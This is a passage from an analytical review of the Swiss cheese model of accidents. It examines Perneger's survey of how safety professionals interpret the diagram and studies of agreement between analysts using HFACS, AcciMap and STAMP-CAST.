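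All these scores depend on Perneger's view of what the model means. Measuring how often the respondents agreed with one another needs no answer key, and although Perneger did not calculate this, his published percentages are enough to work it out. Two of the 85 respondents picked at random would give the same response, ticked or not, to about 67% of the 25 statements. Two people ticking at random at the respondents' average rate would agree on 56%, because both would leave most boxes empty.

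Researchers often correct for this with kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here kappa is (67 − 56) / (100 − 56) = 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, even though some of the statements were very easy. For example, only one respondent ticked the statement that hospitals could make care safer by adding a hole.

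Experience did not seem to help. Scores were not associated with age, previous work in quality management, risk management or safety science, or how much people thought they knew about patient safety. People who said they were "very familiar" with the model did no better than those who said they were "quite familiar". Perneger found this gap between people's confidence and their interpretation of the model striking.

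However, the comparison between "very" and "quite" familiar is a weak test. With groups of 45 and 40 people and such widely spread scores, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of one point, which matters because the average respondent scored only 3.3 points above a blank form. Perneger could have made a better comparison with the 74 people who did not know the model well but had also filled in the quiz, but he left them out of the analysis. If they had scored as high as the others, most of what the survey measured would have been common sense about cheese.

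### Was the answer key right?

Perneger wrote the answer key himself and described the questionnaire's reliability and validity as untested. Other experts had already persuaded him to change his mind about two statements. He had originally marked it wrong to call a slice "a health care professional", but later accepted that someone whose main job is to prevent errors or harm could be a barrier. He had also marked it wrong to call the arrow the series of events leading to a medical error, because the arrow ends in harm to a patient, not in an error. But the two sometimes coincide, as when a surgeon operates on the wrong side of the body.

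These changes made little difference to the overall result. The average would have been about 66% if Perneger had kept marking both statements wrong, and about 64% if he had marked both right. The changes matter more for the arrow, where 60% of respondents ticked the disputed statement, making it the most popular answer of all. Under the original key, all of them would have made a mistake.

Some of the statements that stayed in the key are open to the same doubt. Only 20% ticked "a hole is an unsafe act", which Perneger marked right. In Reason's 1997 drawing, unsafe acts are outside the row of slices. Someone who had studied that drawing closely would say that an unsafe act causes a hole, and would lose a point. Reason's 2000 article also allows this reading, because it describes active failures as making holes in the defences. In the 1990 drawing, unsafe acts have their own slice, but the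 quiz did not offer "as a slice" as a place for the active error.

So some of the respondents' "mistakes" may have been correct answers about a different version of the model. Perneger similarly says that the variety of answers is easier to understand given how much the model changed between 1990 and 2000. But people who learned different versions, and call them all "the Swiss cheese model", can still misunderstand each other.

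The format probably made the respondents look more confused than they were, because an empty box can mean "no", "not sure" or "I have already answered". The key had four right answers to the question about holes: a latent error, an unsafe act, an opportunity for error and a weakness in defences. A sensible person might tick only "a weakness in defences against error", feel that this covered the matter, and score 2 out of 5. Respondents ticked only about eight of the 25 boxes on average, so many of them may have done something like this.

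This matters most for the low figures on latent errors (32.9%) and unsafe acts (20.0%). Perneger took them to mean that few people understood that a hole is one or the other. He also suggested that the model had been "almost too successful" in moving attention from individuals to the system. But if people saw only systemic causes in the holes, most should have ticked "a latent error", and two thirds did not. At least 40 of the 85 ticked neither. It seems more likely that these respondents thought of a hole as any kind of weakness, without asking how it got there.

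Perneger's survey hid the diagram's labels, which is a problem mainly for the responses about the arrow. With "Hazards" printed at one end and "Losses" at the other, the statement "the path from hazard to patient harm" would have almost restated the labels. The unlabelled version was a reasonable test of what people remembered about the model, but a less good test of how they read the diagram in a meeting or a textbook, where the labels are usually present. The arrow had also changed direction since 1990.

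People volunteered for the quiz, and Perneger thought that those most interested in patient safety were probably over-represented. If so, a random sample of hospital staff would have done worse. But respondents filled in the quiz at a conference booth and may have been in a hurry, and many were probably not reading in their first language. Both factors would make the confusion look greater than it was, and nobody knows whether they outweighed the effect of using volunteers.

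### Confusion about the picture or about the world

The survey measured how people matched words to parts of a drawing. Respondents did not have to analyse an accident, choose a remedy or predict anything. A nurse may know exactly how an overdose happens without knowing which part of the diagram represents her slip. 68 of the 85 respondents did not tick "an unsafe act" as the meaning of a hole, but it doesn't follow that these quality managers think unsafe acts are harmless.

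Perneger feared that people who talk about the Swiss cheese model don't notice when their listeners mean something else by it, and this concern follows from his results. He also argued that a shared culture of safety would be hard to build until most people agreed on what the model means. His results don't support that second claim well, because hospital staff can share a habit of reporting their mistakes without agreeing on what the tip of the arrow represents.

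Some misreadings would make no practical difference. If the ward manager thinks the wrong pump setting is a hole and the safety officer thinks it is the tail of the arrow, they can still agree that a nurse set 48 on the wrong pump and that nobody caught it.

Other misreadings would change what people do. Of the 85 respondents, 29 thought the arrow was the patient's trajectory through the health care system. If one of them investigated the pump death, they would naturally take the slices to be the places the patient passed through, such as the admissions desk, the pharmacy and the ward. The three layers that should have stopped the morphine would all be inside the last slice. The investigator might spend a week on the admissions desk, which had nothing to do with the death.

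Procedures that alleviate the consequences of an error are another example, because only 14 people counted them as slices. On the pump ward, the hourly round to watch the patient's breathing is one of these procedures. It can't prevent a wrong setting and only helps after the morphine has started to flow too fast, but it may still save the patient. A safety team that thinks of layers only as ways to prevent errors could easily leave the round off its list and not notice when the night shift stops doing it.

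On the quiz question about how to make care safer, 76 of the 85 respondents ticked plugging a hole and 27 ticked adding a slice, so at least 49 ticked plugging a hole but not adding a slice. If they thought the number of slices was fixed, this is a serious limitation. On the pump ward, they would fill the vacant post to restore the second nurse's check, but would not think of buying a pump that blocks dangerous settings.

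But the respondents may have understood the option of adding a slice and rejected it. *Understanding Major Process Incidents through the Swiss Cheese Model*, a conference paper for chemical engineers, argues that piling up safeguards "is not the solution" and that it is better to maintain fewer of them well. Its author knows the model, and the opinion is sometimes right. If a ward adds a third signature from the same overworked nurses, for example, the new slice will have a hole in the same place as the old one. Perneger asked how to make care safer "using the 'Swiss cheese' metaphor", and respondents could take this as a question about the diagram or as a request for advice. Someone who shared the paper's opinion and took it as a request for advice would leave the box for adding a slice empty and lose a point.

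A better test would give people a short account of an accident, such as the pump death, and a blank copy of the diagram. They would write each fact where they thought it belonged, then name two changes they would make on the ward. Researchers could then see whether people who read the diagram differently also recommend different changes, or whether the confusion is only about the picture. Larouzee and Le Coze ask a version of this question in their comment on Perneger's results, wondering how the model helps to represent reality when people understand it differently. They call the question empirical, but they offer no data and answer it by pointing to the model's success as a shared tool.

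### Evidence since 2005

Nobody seems to have repeated Perneger's survey, with the same questionnaire or an improved one. In a 2023 review of metaphors in safety science, Bracco and Ivaldi described observers' perceptions of the drawing as "uncharted territory" in the literature. Later writers have mostly cited Perneger's numbers, and not always accurately. Larouzee and Le Coze, for example, report that half the respondents understood the arrow correctly and "the other half" thought it led to an error. But respondents could tick both statements, and at least seven did, because the two statements got 92 ticks from 85 people.

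Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries about their methods, including nine full-time accident investigators. The interviews averaged 70 minutes. They wanted to know why newer methods that treat an accident as the product of a whole system were popular with researchers but rare in industry. The study included the Swiss cheese model as an example of the traditional techniques. Most practitioners had not heard of the newer methods.

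These interviews are evidence about why people choose the model. One investigator found it "a very natural way of investigating", because he could picture the barriers being broken and ask why, though he added that some people really hate it. About a third of the interviewees said they preferred a method that suited their way of thinking. A health and safety professional said validity came "very much down the line", after speed and whether other people understood the technique. Given Perneger's results, people may choose the Swiss cheese model because others seem to understand it, when those others only think they do.

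Underwood and Waterson also asked their interviewees to describe the "systems approach to accident analysis", the idea behind the newer methods. Five practitioners confused "systemic" with "systematic", and five more could not define the approach. Interactions between components are central to it, but only 20% to 30% of the practitioners in each group mentioned them, compared with four of the six researchers (67%). The sample was small and not representative, but the results suggest that vague terms are not limited to the Swiss cheese model. Safety professionals pick up many of their terms from colleagues and conferences, and those of rival models seem to lose precision in the same way.

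Perneger's respondents answered alone, but investigators often work in groups. One interviewee described how inspectors in his organisation present their findings to colleagues, who challenge the evidence and the conclusions. People who begin with different ideas of a hole might settle on one during such a discussion. That idea might simply be the senior inspector's, and their agreement would not make it more correct. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, held interviews and focus groups with another 29 safety experts, but they too studied how people choose methods, not how they read diagrams.

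Some experts think the problem is poor teaching. In *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety* (2022), Douglas Wiegmann and colleagues write that people often misunderstand several aspects of the theory behind the drawing, which the article calls the Theory of Active and Latent Failures. The article is a narrative review that tries to correct these misunderstandings. It offers the judgment of people who know the field well (Wiegmann helped to develop HFACS, the list of cause categories), but it does not measure how common the misunderstandings are.

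Wiegmann's view implies that the diagram has a correct reading, which most people could learn. Larouzee and Le Coze expect people to read a drawing like this in different ways. Perneger found that familiarity with the model did not raise the score, which is weak evidence against the idea that more teaching would help, but this depends on what people had been taught. If teachers disagree about the model, their students will too, however well they learn it.

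Teachers do disagree. These examples come from training material and safety articles for professionals:

- In the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, the slices are levels of defence against error, and the error is the thing that tries to get through them. A good student would put the error on the arrow, which is wrong by Perneger's key.
- RCEMLearning, a British teaching site for emergency medicine, has errors as the holes in the cheese. Its students would get the point.
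- A safety article from the US Air Force's 908th Flying Training Wing puts unsafe acts in one slice and latent failures in others, so that the slices are levels at which people can fail. This is close to the 1990 drawing.
- For AHRQ, a slice is a precaution against one particular hazard. For wrong-site surgery the slices include a rule for marking left and right on X-rays, and a second check of the marked site in the operating room.
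- In a teaching guide from NHS Wales, the slices also stand for the design of the system, its culture, education and training.

The last two readings differ on whether hazards share slices. On AHRQ's reading, a ward has a separate row of slices for each hazard, such as morphine overdoses or falls. On the Welsh reading, some slices, such as culture, are in every row. A manager counting the layers between a patient and an overdose would get different numbers from the two readings, and one who counted culture would also have trouble saying when that layer had failed.

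An article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares the slices with the decks of the *Bonhomme Richard*, a warship on which a fire spread from deck to deck. This surprisingly literal reading is sensible because a steel deck is a barrier against fire, but it would not help with a case involving morphine.

### Misreadings that the drawing invites

Some of the inconsistent interpretation may come from the drawing itself. In *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) go through the model's visual features and ask what each might lead people to believe. Their paper is a conceptual review, and they did not show the drawing to anyone, so their list is a set of hypotheses about readers, some more plausible than others.

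Bracco and Ivaldi point out that the slices looked more solid with each version of the diagram, from flat rectangles in 1990 to thick pieces of cheese with shadows by 2000. They suspect that this makes people think of physical barriers, such as railings, and forget procedures and the actions of staff. In support, they cite Perneger's survey, where they say respondents did not recognise procedures as barriers because these seemed too abstract.

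The survey doesn't show this. Perneger didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and the statement was about procedures that alleviate the consequences of an error. Respondents may have objected to "alleviates the consequences" rather than to "procedure". More than 60% of them accepted "a defence that prevents the occurrence of an error" as a slice, though that phrase isn't very concrete either. To test the idea, Perneger would have had to ask about both a procedure that prevents errors, such as the second nurse's check, and a physical barrier that does the same.

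Their other suggestions are easier to believe. All the slices are the same size, so people may assume that all the safeguards are equally good. On the pump ward, the label and the hourly round would look like equal protection, although a nurse can overlook a label far more easily than a patient who is barely breathing. The slices stand in a neat row, so someone might think of moving one sideways to make the system safer, which means nothing on a real ward. The picture is also still, whereas Reason wanted people to imagine the holes moving and wrote in 1997 that a moving picture would represent the metaphor best. A manager who takes the drawing literally will look for fixed, easily visible faults, and so will find the worn label but miss the second nurse's lapse.

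Bracco and Ivaldi also note that in Reason's 1990 drawing, latent failures were darker ellipses and active failures were rounder and lighter. In the later versions, all the holes look alike. This could help explain why so few of Perneger's respondents said that a hole is either a latent error or an unsafe act, since the 2000 picture doesn't distinguish the two. A new survey could easily check this by giving half the respondents the old drawing and the rest the new one.

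They also complain that every hole in the drawing is bad. Breaking a rule would count as a hole, yet people sometimes prevent an accident by departing from a procedure. Their example is US Airways flight 1549, which lost both engines after hitting birds in 2009. The crew landed on the Hudson River instead of returning to LaGuardia airport as the controllers suggested, and everyone survived. The example is not ideal, because it is debatable whether a captain who declines a controller's suggestion has violated anything. But the general point is sound, and it can affect an investigation. An investigator who sees every departure from procedure as a hole will record one when a nurse skips a form to reach a patient sooner.

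The misreading most likely to do harm is that the holes are independent, and neither Perneger's quiz nor any later study has tested whether practitioners make it. Two holes are independent if one being open makes the other no more likely to be open. On the pump ward they are not, since one vacancy weakens two layers. Nancy Leveson, one of the model's best-known critics, takes the drawing to assume that the barriers are independent. Larouzee and Le Coze, who quote her, think the model looks at the system as a whole. Perneger's summary describes the holes as opening and closing "at random" and lining up "by chance", which makes it easy to forget that one staffing decision can open several of them at once. Specialists disagree about this, so a hospital committee looking at three slices in a row is unlikely to guess that two of them may fail together.

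## Experiments on whether analysts find the same holes

One way to make the Swiss cheese model less vague is to list the possible holes and train people to use the list. Shappell and Wiegmann, two American specialists in aviation accidents, did this in the late 1990s. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000), they praised Reason for making investigators look beyond the pilot, but complained that "the theory never defines what the 'holes in the cheese' really are". They argued that investigators need to know this to identify the holes after an accident or, better, to find them before one.

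Dekker (2002), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, made much the same complaint. He thought the model was useful for thinking about the effort it takes to keep a system safe, but that it doesn't explain what the holes consist of, why they are there, why they change over time or how they line up. He left these questions to whoever investigates a particular accident, whereas Shappell and Wiegmann tried to list what the holes consist of in any accident. If their list, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), works, two trained people who analyse the same accident should find the same holes. Researchers have tested this many times, and their results vary widely.

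### How HFACS defines a hole

Shappell and Wiegmann built the first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the Army, the Air Force and civil aviation. The version of 2000 had 17 categories. Later versions have 19, on four levels that correspond to four of the five planes in Reason's 1990 drawing. The pump death could be coded like this:

| Level | Categories | On the pump ward |
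|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations | A nurse sets 48 on the wrong pump, and the second nurse signs without looking |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment, technological environment, adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, communication and coordination, fitness for duty | The pumps look alike, the label has worn off, and the nurse is tired |
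| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | The ward manager runs the shift a nurse short and has known about the label for months |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process | The hospital keeps both pump models to save money |

HFACS has no level for the fifth plane, the defences, so an analyst has to file weaknesses in the label, the second check and the hourly round under the people or decisions behind them. For example, Dekker lists the defences that failed in the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. One was a water curtain that could reach only 40 feet, while the gas escaped from more than 100 feet up. In Reason's 2000 article, that shortfall would be a hole. An HFACS analyst would have to ask who bought or approved the curtain, and would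 probably put it under resource management or the technological environment.

HFACS is also based on the older view that somebody upstream made a mistake. Shappell and Wiegmann write about latent failures and the "fallible decisions" of senior managers, so an analyst using HFACS would still record a resource management failure for the hospital that sensibly bought a scanner instead of new pumps.

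These choices make "hole" more definite, since a hole is now a failure that fits one of 19 descriptions. But the descriptions leave some room for judgment. The nurse's wrong setting could be a skill-based error, which happens during routine work with little conscious thought. It could also be a decision error, in which someone carries out a wrong plan as intended, because she meant to set 48. Since the label had worn off, an analyst could even argue for a perceptual error. Her tiredness is an adverse mental state if it is mental fatigue and an adverse physiological state if it is physical fatigue, and "the nurse was tired" in a report could mean either. The second nurse's signature is a routine violation if everyone on the ward signs without looking, an exceptional violation if she did it only that night, and a skill-based error if she meant to look and forgot.

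Shappell and Wiegmann define a routine violation as a habitual one that people in authority tolerate, so an investigator who finds one must "by definition" look further up for the people who are not enforcing the rule. The definition alone should not establish a management failure, but someone who codes the careless signature as routine has found a latent failure in the ward's management before asking the manager anything.

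### Measuring agreement between analysts

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of judgments on which two analysts agree, but it can be very misleading when the list of codes is long. Suppose two analysts read the same accident report with a list of 100 codes, and each marks the codes that apply. Each of them marks ten, and four of these are the same:

| | B marks the code | B leaves it out | Total |
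|---|---|---|---|
| A marks the code | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A leaves it out | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Between them, the two analysts marked 16 of the 100 codes as causes of the accident, and they agreed on four of those. Their agreement rises to 88 of the 100 codes if the 84 that neither marked are counted, but many of these were never in question. The US military's list, for instance, includes a code for tensing the muscles incorrectly in a high-g turn, which nobody would choose for a helicopter that hit a power line.

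Kappa corrects for this, as it did for Perneger's quiz. If the analysts had each marked ten codes at random, both would have marked a given code 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and both would have left it out 90% × 90% = 81% of the time. They would have agreed on 82% of the codes by chance. They actually agreed on 88%, which is 6 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 6/18 = 0.33.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. Some versions set chance agreement at 50%, as if each analyst tossed a coin for every code. The same table then gives (88 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.76. The two analysts now seem to agree well, because they get credit for every irrelevant code they both left out.

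Any cutoff for an acceptable kappa is a convention. Ergai's 2013 doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, quotes two common ones. Landis and Koch call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Krippendorff, who devised a similar coefficient called alpha, wanted at least 0.8 before relying on the data, and would draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. A value of 0.65 is therefore substantial by the first convention but too low even for tentative conclusions by the second.

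### The evidence that analysts agree

The developers of HFACS ran most of its early tests and found good agreement between raters. According to Ergai, three raters at a time sorted the causes of US military accidents, and kappa for each pair rose from between 0.65 and 0.70 in the first studies to about 0.95 in the later ones, as the developers improved the definitions. In the largest study, five raters classified more than 6,000 causes from 2,500 general aviation accidents with an average kappa of 0.72. Li and Harris, who did not develop HFACS, had an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist code 523 accidents from Taiwan's air force. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across categories.

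Two or three people who analyze many accidents together may develop shared habits of their own, so a better test would use many analysts who had learned the system separately. Ergai's own study comes closest. She recruited 125 safety professionals from various industries who had just finished a two-day HFACS course, and asked them to sort 95 causes, five for each category. The causes came from real accident reports, reduced to single statements such as "The captain chose to continue fishing despite the severe weather predictions". On average, two professionals picked the same category for 69% of the statements and the same level for 85%.

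Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.67 on the category and 0.79 on the level. It varied a good deal from one category to another:

| Level | Agreement on the level | Weakest category | Strongest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Decision errors, 0.46 | Routine violations, 0.76 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 0.80 | Adverse physiological states, 0.63 | Physical environment, 0.82 |
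| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 | Failure to correct a known problem, 0.82 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 | Organisational climate, 0.80 |

Nine of the 19 categories fell below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Three of the five weakest were about supervision, which is a problem for a tool meant to identify latent conditions. For example, Ergai wrote one statement to describe a supervisor's failure to correct a known problem. Of the professionals, 36% chose that category, 34% chose inadequate supervision and 14% chose poor communication.

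Still, these are good results for people with two days of training, and far better than one would expect from people who had only seen the drawing. Two weeks later, Ergai gave the statements again to 59 of the participants, and agreement between them was about the same. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, including Shappell and Wiegmann, published the study in 2016 as *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They concluded that HFACS was reliable but that its training could improve.

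The test was easier than an investigation, though, because someone had already read each accident report, decided what the causes were and written each cause as a single sentence. Ergai had also tried the statements on ten graduate students and revised those that confused them or that most of them got wrong. Using prepared statements was a sensible way to find out whether people understand the categories, but it removed some of the ambiguity that investigators face, such as whether the nurse's tiredness was mental or physical.

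Similar figures come from heart surgery. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues (2017), in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, had three trained analysts sort problems that observers had recorded in operating rooms at two hospital systems, one a teaching system and one not. Kappa was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in the other. HFACS can therefore at least describe weaknesses when there is no accident to explain. Here too, though, the analysts did not have to find the problems themselves.

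Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 that reported data on reliability. They found that most of the papers reported acceptable agreement, and that agreement was higher when analysts had more training and when organisations had changed the original framework less.

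### The military versions

Some critics had found HFACS too coarse to detect specific problems or suggest remedies, so the US Department of Defense added 147 detailed codes, known as nanocodes, beneath categories much like the original ones. The category "skill-based errors", for instance, now contained six codes, including checklist error and breakdown in visual scan. In 2005 the armed services agreed to use this version for all kinds of accidents.

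O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, tested the department's version of the codes on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers. They had received 25 hours of teaching in human factors and aerospace medicine, including two hours of practice with the codes. As a graded assignment, 58 of them coded an aeroplane accident and 65 coded a helicopter accident. Unlike Ergai's professionals, they read an account of an accident and had to decide for themselves what had caused it.

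The students agreed more about what had not caused the accidents than about what had. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% met O'Connor's standard of agreement in the aeroplane case and 88% in the helicopter case. Only seven codes in the aeroplane case and ten in the helicopter case were chosen by at least half of the students, and none of these met the standard.

That last figure reflects a strict standard. For a yes-or-no choice, O'Connor's coefficient is 0 when half the raters choose a code and 1 when all or none of them do. His pass mark of 0.6 requires about 89% of raters to make the same choice. One code for inadequate oversight by commanders failed even though 88% of the students had chosen it. A reader who considers 88% good agreement would rate the students' consistency more favourably.

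The comparison with experts is more worrying. Two psychologists with experience of investigating accidents agreed on 21 codes for the aeroplane accident. The students matched them significantly more often than chance on six of these. Two of the six are doubtful, because they are missing from the paper's list of codes that at least half the students chose. Students did worst on supervision and the organisation. The experts chose seven codes at those levels, and apart from one of the doubtful codes, inadequate leadership oversight was the only one that most students chose. Only about 10% saw that a supervisor had directed someone to break a rule, and 22% saw a problem in the organisation's values or culture.

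Two later studies repeated the pattern. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, asked 22 military officers to code an incident from an interview with someone involved in it. The average kappa was 0.75, which would normally count as substantial agreement. But only 22.5% of the codes that officers had selected as causes reached 50% agreement, compared with 84.4% of the codes they had not selected. According to Ergai, the researchers used "free" kappa. That version usually treats chance agreement as coin-tossing, so the 0.75 may come largely from the boxes that the officers left empty, as in the example of the 100 codes.

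O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, then tested whether working in teams would help, since real investigation boards discuss their findings. They divided 204 students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. Agreement between groups reached 50% for 91.0% of the unselected codes but only 14.6% of the selected ones. Discussion may well have produced agreement within each group, but the groups reached different conclusions.

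The percentages for selected codes may exaggerate the disagreement. If a code counts as selected when even one officer or group picks it, every unusual choice adds a failure to agree. Still, a commander who reads that an investigation found "complacency" would want to know how likely another team was to find it, and these studies give little reason for confidence.

The Australian Defence Force has its own version of HFACS, also with detailed codes. Ergai reports a study by Olsen and Shorrock (2010) in which 11 air force air traffic controllers, with different amounts of training, coded two incident reports. They agreed 39.9% of the time on the category and 19.8% on the detailed code. Four people who recoded five reports 4 to 20 months later chose the same category as before only 36% to 46% of the time. With so few people and reports, the exact figures don't mean much, but they are hard to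 call good.

Training does not seem to keep analysts in agreement for long. In *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, Cotter and Yesilbas (2018) had three instructor pilots practise with the US military version of HFACS before using it on 347 Air Force accident reports. Agreement between the pilots was 72% in the last round of training, but 53% in a random sample of the reports they then coded. Each pilot was much more consistent with himself than with the others, at 79% to 93%, so they had probably drifted into slightly different personal versions of the system.

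### Burnham's letter and Shappell's reply

Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center objected to the favourable review in the journal that had published it (Burnham 2017). He wrote that the review had misrepresented O'Connor's three studies by listing them as reliable. Overall agreement in those studies was acceptable, but only because raters were good at "rejecting nanocodes that clearly did not apply to the mishaps". Eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability. Of the six that had, Burnham counted five as finding HFACS or its military version unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents (classes C and D) from 1 October 2015 because of this unreliability.

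Burnham is right about O'Connor's studies. Reporting only the overall figure hides the result that matters, because people use the codes to find out what caused accidents. His count of five out of six is less reliable. He does not name all the studies in it, and one may be a paper that its journal has since retracted. He also left out the study by Ergai and colleagues, which had appeared the year before and used 125 analysts.

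Shappell replied that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS but additions that each organisation makes for its own purposes. He thought it imprudent to discard the whole framework when the department could have reduced the number of codes. He gave other reasons for the poor agreement in some studies, including too little training, too few accidents and a task that required analysts to identify the causes before classifying them.

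Part of this reply is convincing. People will agree less often when they choose from 147 codes than from 19, whatever the codes are, and the Australian figures fell from 40% to 20% when the researchers moved from categories to detailed codes. But agreement on the categories was already low at 40%, and the extra codes can't explain that. The Australian analysts may have had too little training or struggled to pick out the causes before coding them.

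The objection to the two-step task is odd, because investigators do both steps in their work. Ergai's design, which presents 95 causes as separate sentences, tests whether people can sort causes. O'Connor's tests whether people who read about the same accident will name the same causes. An organisation that wants to compare its accidents over ten years needs people to do both, because a rise in "inadequate supervision" could come from worse supervisors or from a new investigator who notices supervisors more.

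Shappell's remedy also makes the results less useful. An analyst can assign the pump death to resource management quite reliably, but that category covers money, staff, buildings and equipment, so a hospital that learns only this would not know to withdraw one of the pumps. The Department of Defense added detail to make the results useful, but analysts then agreed less. One could probably design an intermediate list, with fewer codes and clearer boundaries, but it would still trade detail against agreement.

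Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, also co-wrote the favourable review, the published version of Ergai's study and the work on surgery. Shappell advised Ergai's dissertation too, and HFACS Inc. trained the participants, though the instructors had no part in writing the test. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and Ergai reported the weak categories plainly. Among the critics, Shorrock had already accused investigators, in a co-written paper, of a witch-hunt for latent offenders. Independent researchers have produced both good and bad results, and the kind of task seems to explain the difference better than the researchers' loyalties do.

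### Do rival methods do any better?

Poor agreement between analysts is a reason to abandon the Swiss cheese model only if another method does better. Perhaps any two people explaining a complicated accident will disagree. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and colleagues (2023) compared three methods whose supporters see them as an advance on Reason's model because they treat an accident as the product of a whole system.

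In AcciMap, developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the analyst places each contributing factor on a chart with levels from government down to equipment, then draws links between factors. In Nancy Leveson's STAMP-CAST, the analyst starts with a diagram of who controls whom and what information the controllers get back, then looks for failures of control or feedback. AcciNet, a newer method, attaches the factors to a network of the tasks that people and machines were doing.

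The accident was a crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, in which an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. Thirty people who worked in safety or a related field attended a one-day workshop, practised each method on a ferry disaster, and then had an hour per method to analyse the Uber crash. They came back four weeks later and analysed the crash again.

Hulme and colleagues made the task easier by supplying the contributing factors, as Ergai had, and even the control diagram and the task network. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement:

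| Method | Factors supplied | Same analyst, a month apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 37 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 17 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 35 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The researchers called these correlations weak to moderate, and all three methods fell short of the level they considered acceptable. With AcciMap, analysts disagreed mostly about the links. When one analyst placed a factor on a level, another typically agreed a little over half the time, but when one drew a link between two factors, another drew the same link only about a quarter of the time. Links matter a great deal in this method because they are supposed to show how a decision in an office led to a death on the road.

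STAMP-CAST scored best, but its analysts had to place 17 factors instead of 35 or 37, so their task was probably simpler. It also seems odd that analysts agreed with one another as closely as they agreed with their own earlier answers. This may be partly because Hulme and colleagues compared different analysts using only ten of the 30 participants, all with at least five years' experience, and only their second attempts, when they had practised more.

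Comparing these numbers with Ergai's 0.67 to conclude that HFACS is more reliable would be unfair. Her professionals had two days of training in one system, whereas the Uber participants learned three in a day, and most knew little about the methods beforehand. No one in the Uber study used the Swiss cheese model, either. The study does show that a more sophisticated theory of accidents doesn't guarantee that its users will agree.

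Earlier studies also found differences between analysts. Hulme and colleagues describe a study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) that compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes identified overlapped by 65% between analyses using STAMP-CAST and by 38% between those using AcciMap. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams use AcciMap on a healthcare case, and the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed more about the people and processes close to the event than about factors higher in the organisation.

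That last result resembles O'Connor's. Whatever the method, analysts seem to agree more easily about what happened at the bedside or in the cockpit than about the organisation behind it. This is unsurprising, since a wrong pump setting leaves a record, while "poor safety culture" is a judgment about many events over several years. Most latent conditions are judgments of this kind, so analysts are likely to agree less about them.

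### The method decides what people look for

The 8% overlap on the Sewol suggests that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of analyst. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made a similar argument, which they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", in a 2009 study of eight accident investigation manuals. A manual's assumptions about how accidents happen direct the investigator to some causes and away from others.

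In January 1982 an Air Florida airliner took off from Washington in icy conditions with too little thrust and crashed into the Potomac River. The captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's warnings that the engine instruments looked wrong. HFACS has a category for poor planning by supervisors, which includes pairing a domineering captain with a timid co-pilot. Shappell and Wiegmann therefore ask in their own report whether whoever paired the crew was equally responsible, though they acknowledge that the official accident report did not specifically address the question.

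Whether the pairing contributed is a good question, and an investigator without the list might never have asked it. But the list has no box for "the pairing was fine", so an analyst can only record that pairing contributed or say nothing about it. If investigators usually ask about the 19 things on the list and seldom about anything else, their databases will mostly record those 19 things as causes. Two analysts with the same list will also tend to agree because they ask about the same things, so their agreement is less informative.

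In 2014, Underwood and Waterson used three methods to analyse the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England, where a passenger train came off the track at a faulty set of points. The methods were AcciMap, STAMP and a Swiss cheese type of model that Australia's transport safety investigators use. Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three could take in the wider system, that STAMP followed systems theory more closely, and that the other two presented the results more compactly. This counts against the claim that Reason's approach is too linear to be useful. The study provides little evidence about reliability, because it compared what the methods could show and did not test whether separate teams would reach the same result.

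### Agreement among analysts who are all wrong

If analysts disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, unless they are describing different parts of the truth. Even when they agree, they may be wrong. Ergai's 125 professionals were classifying sentences from accident reports. They mostly agreed about where each cause belonged, and they would have agreed just as well if the reports had named the wrong causes. They were not asked whether, for example, a captain's decision to go on fishing actually sank the ship.

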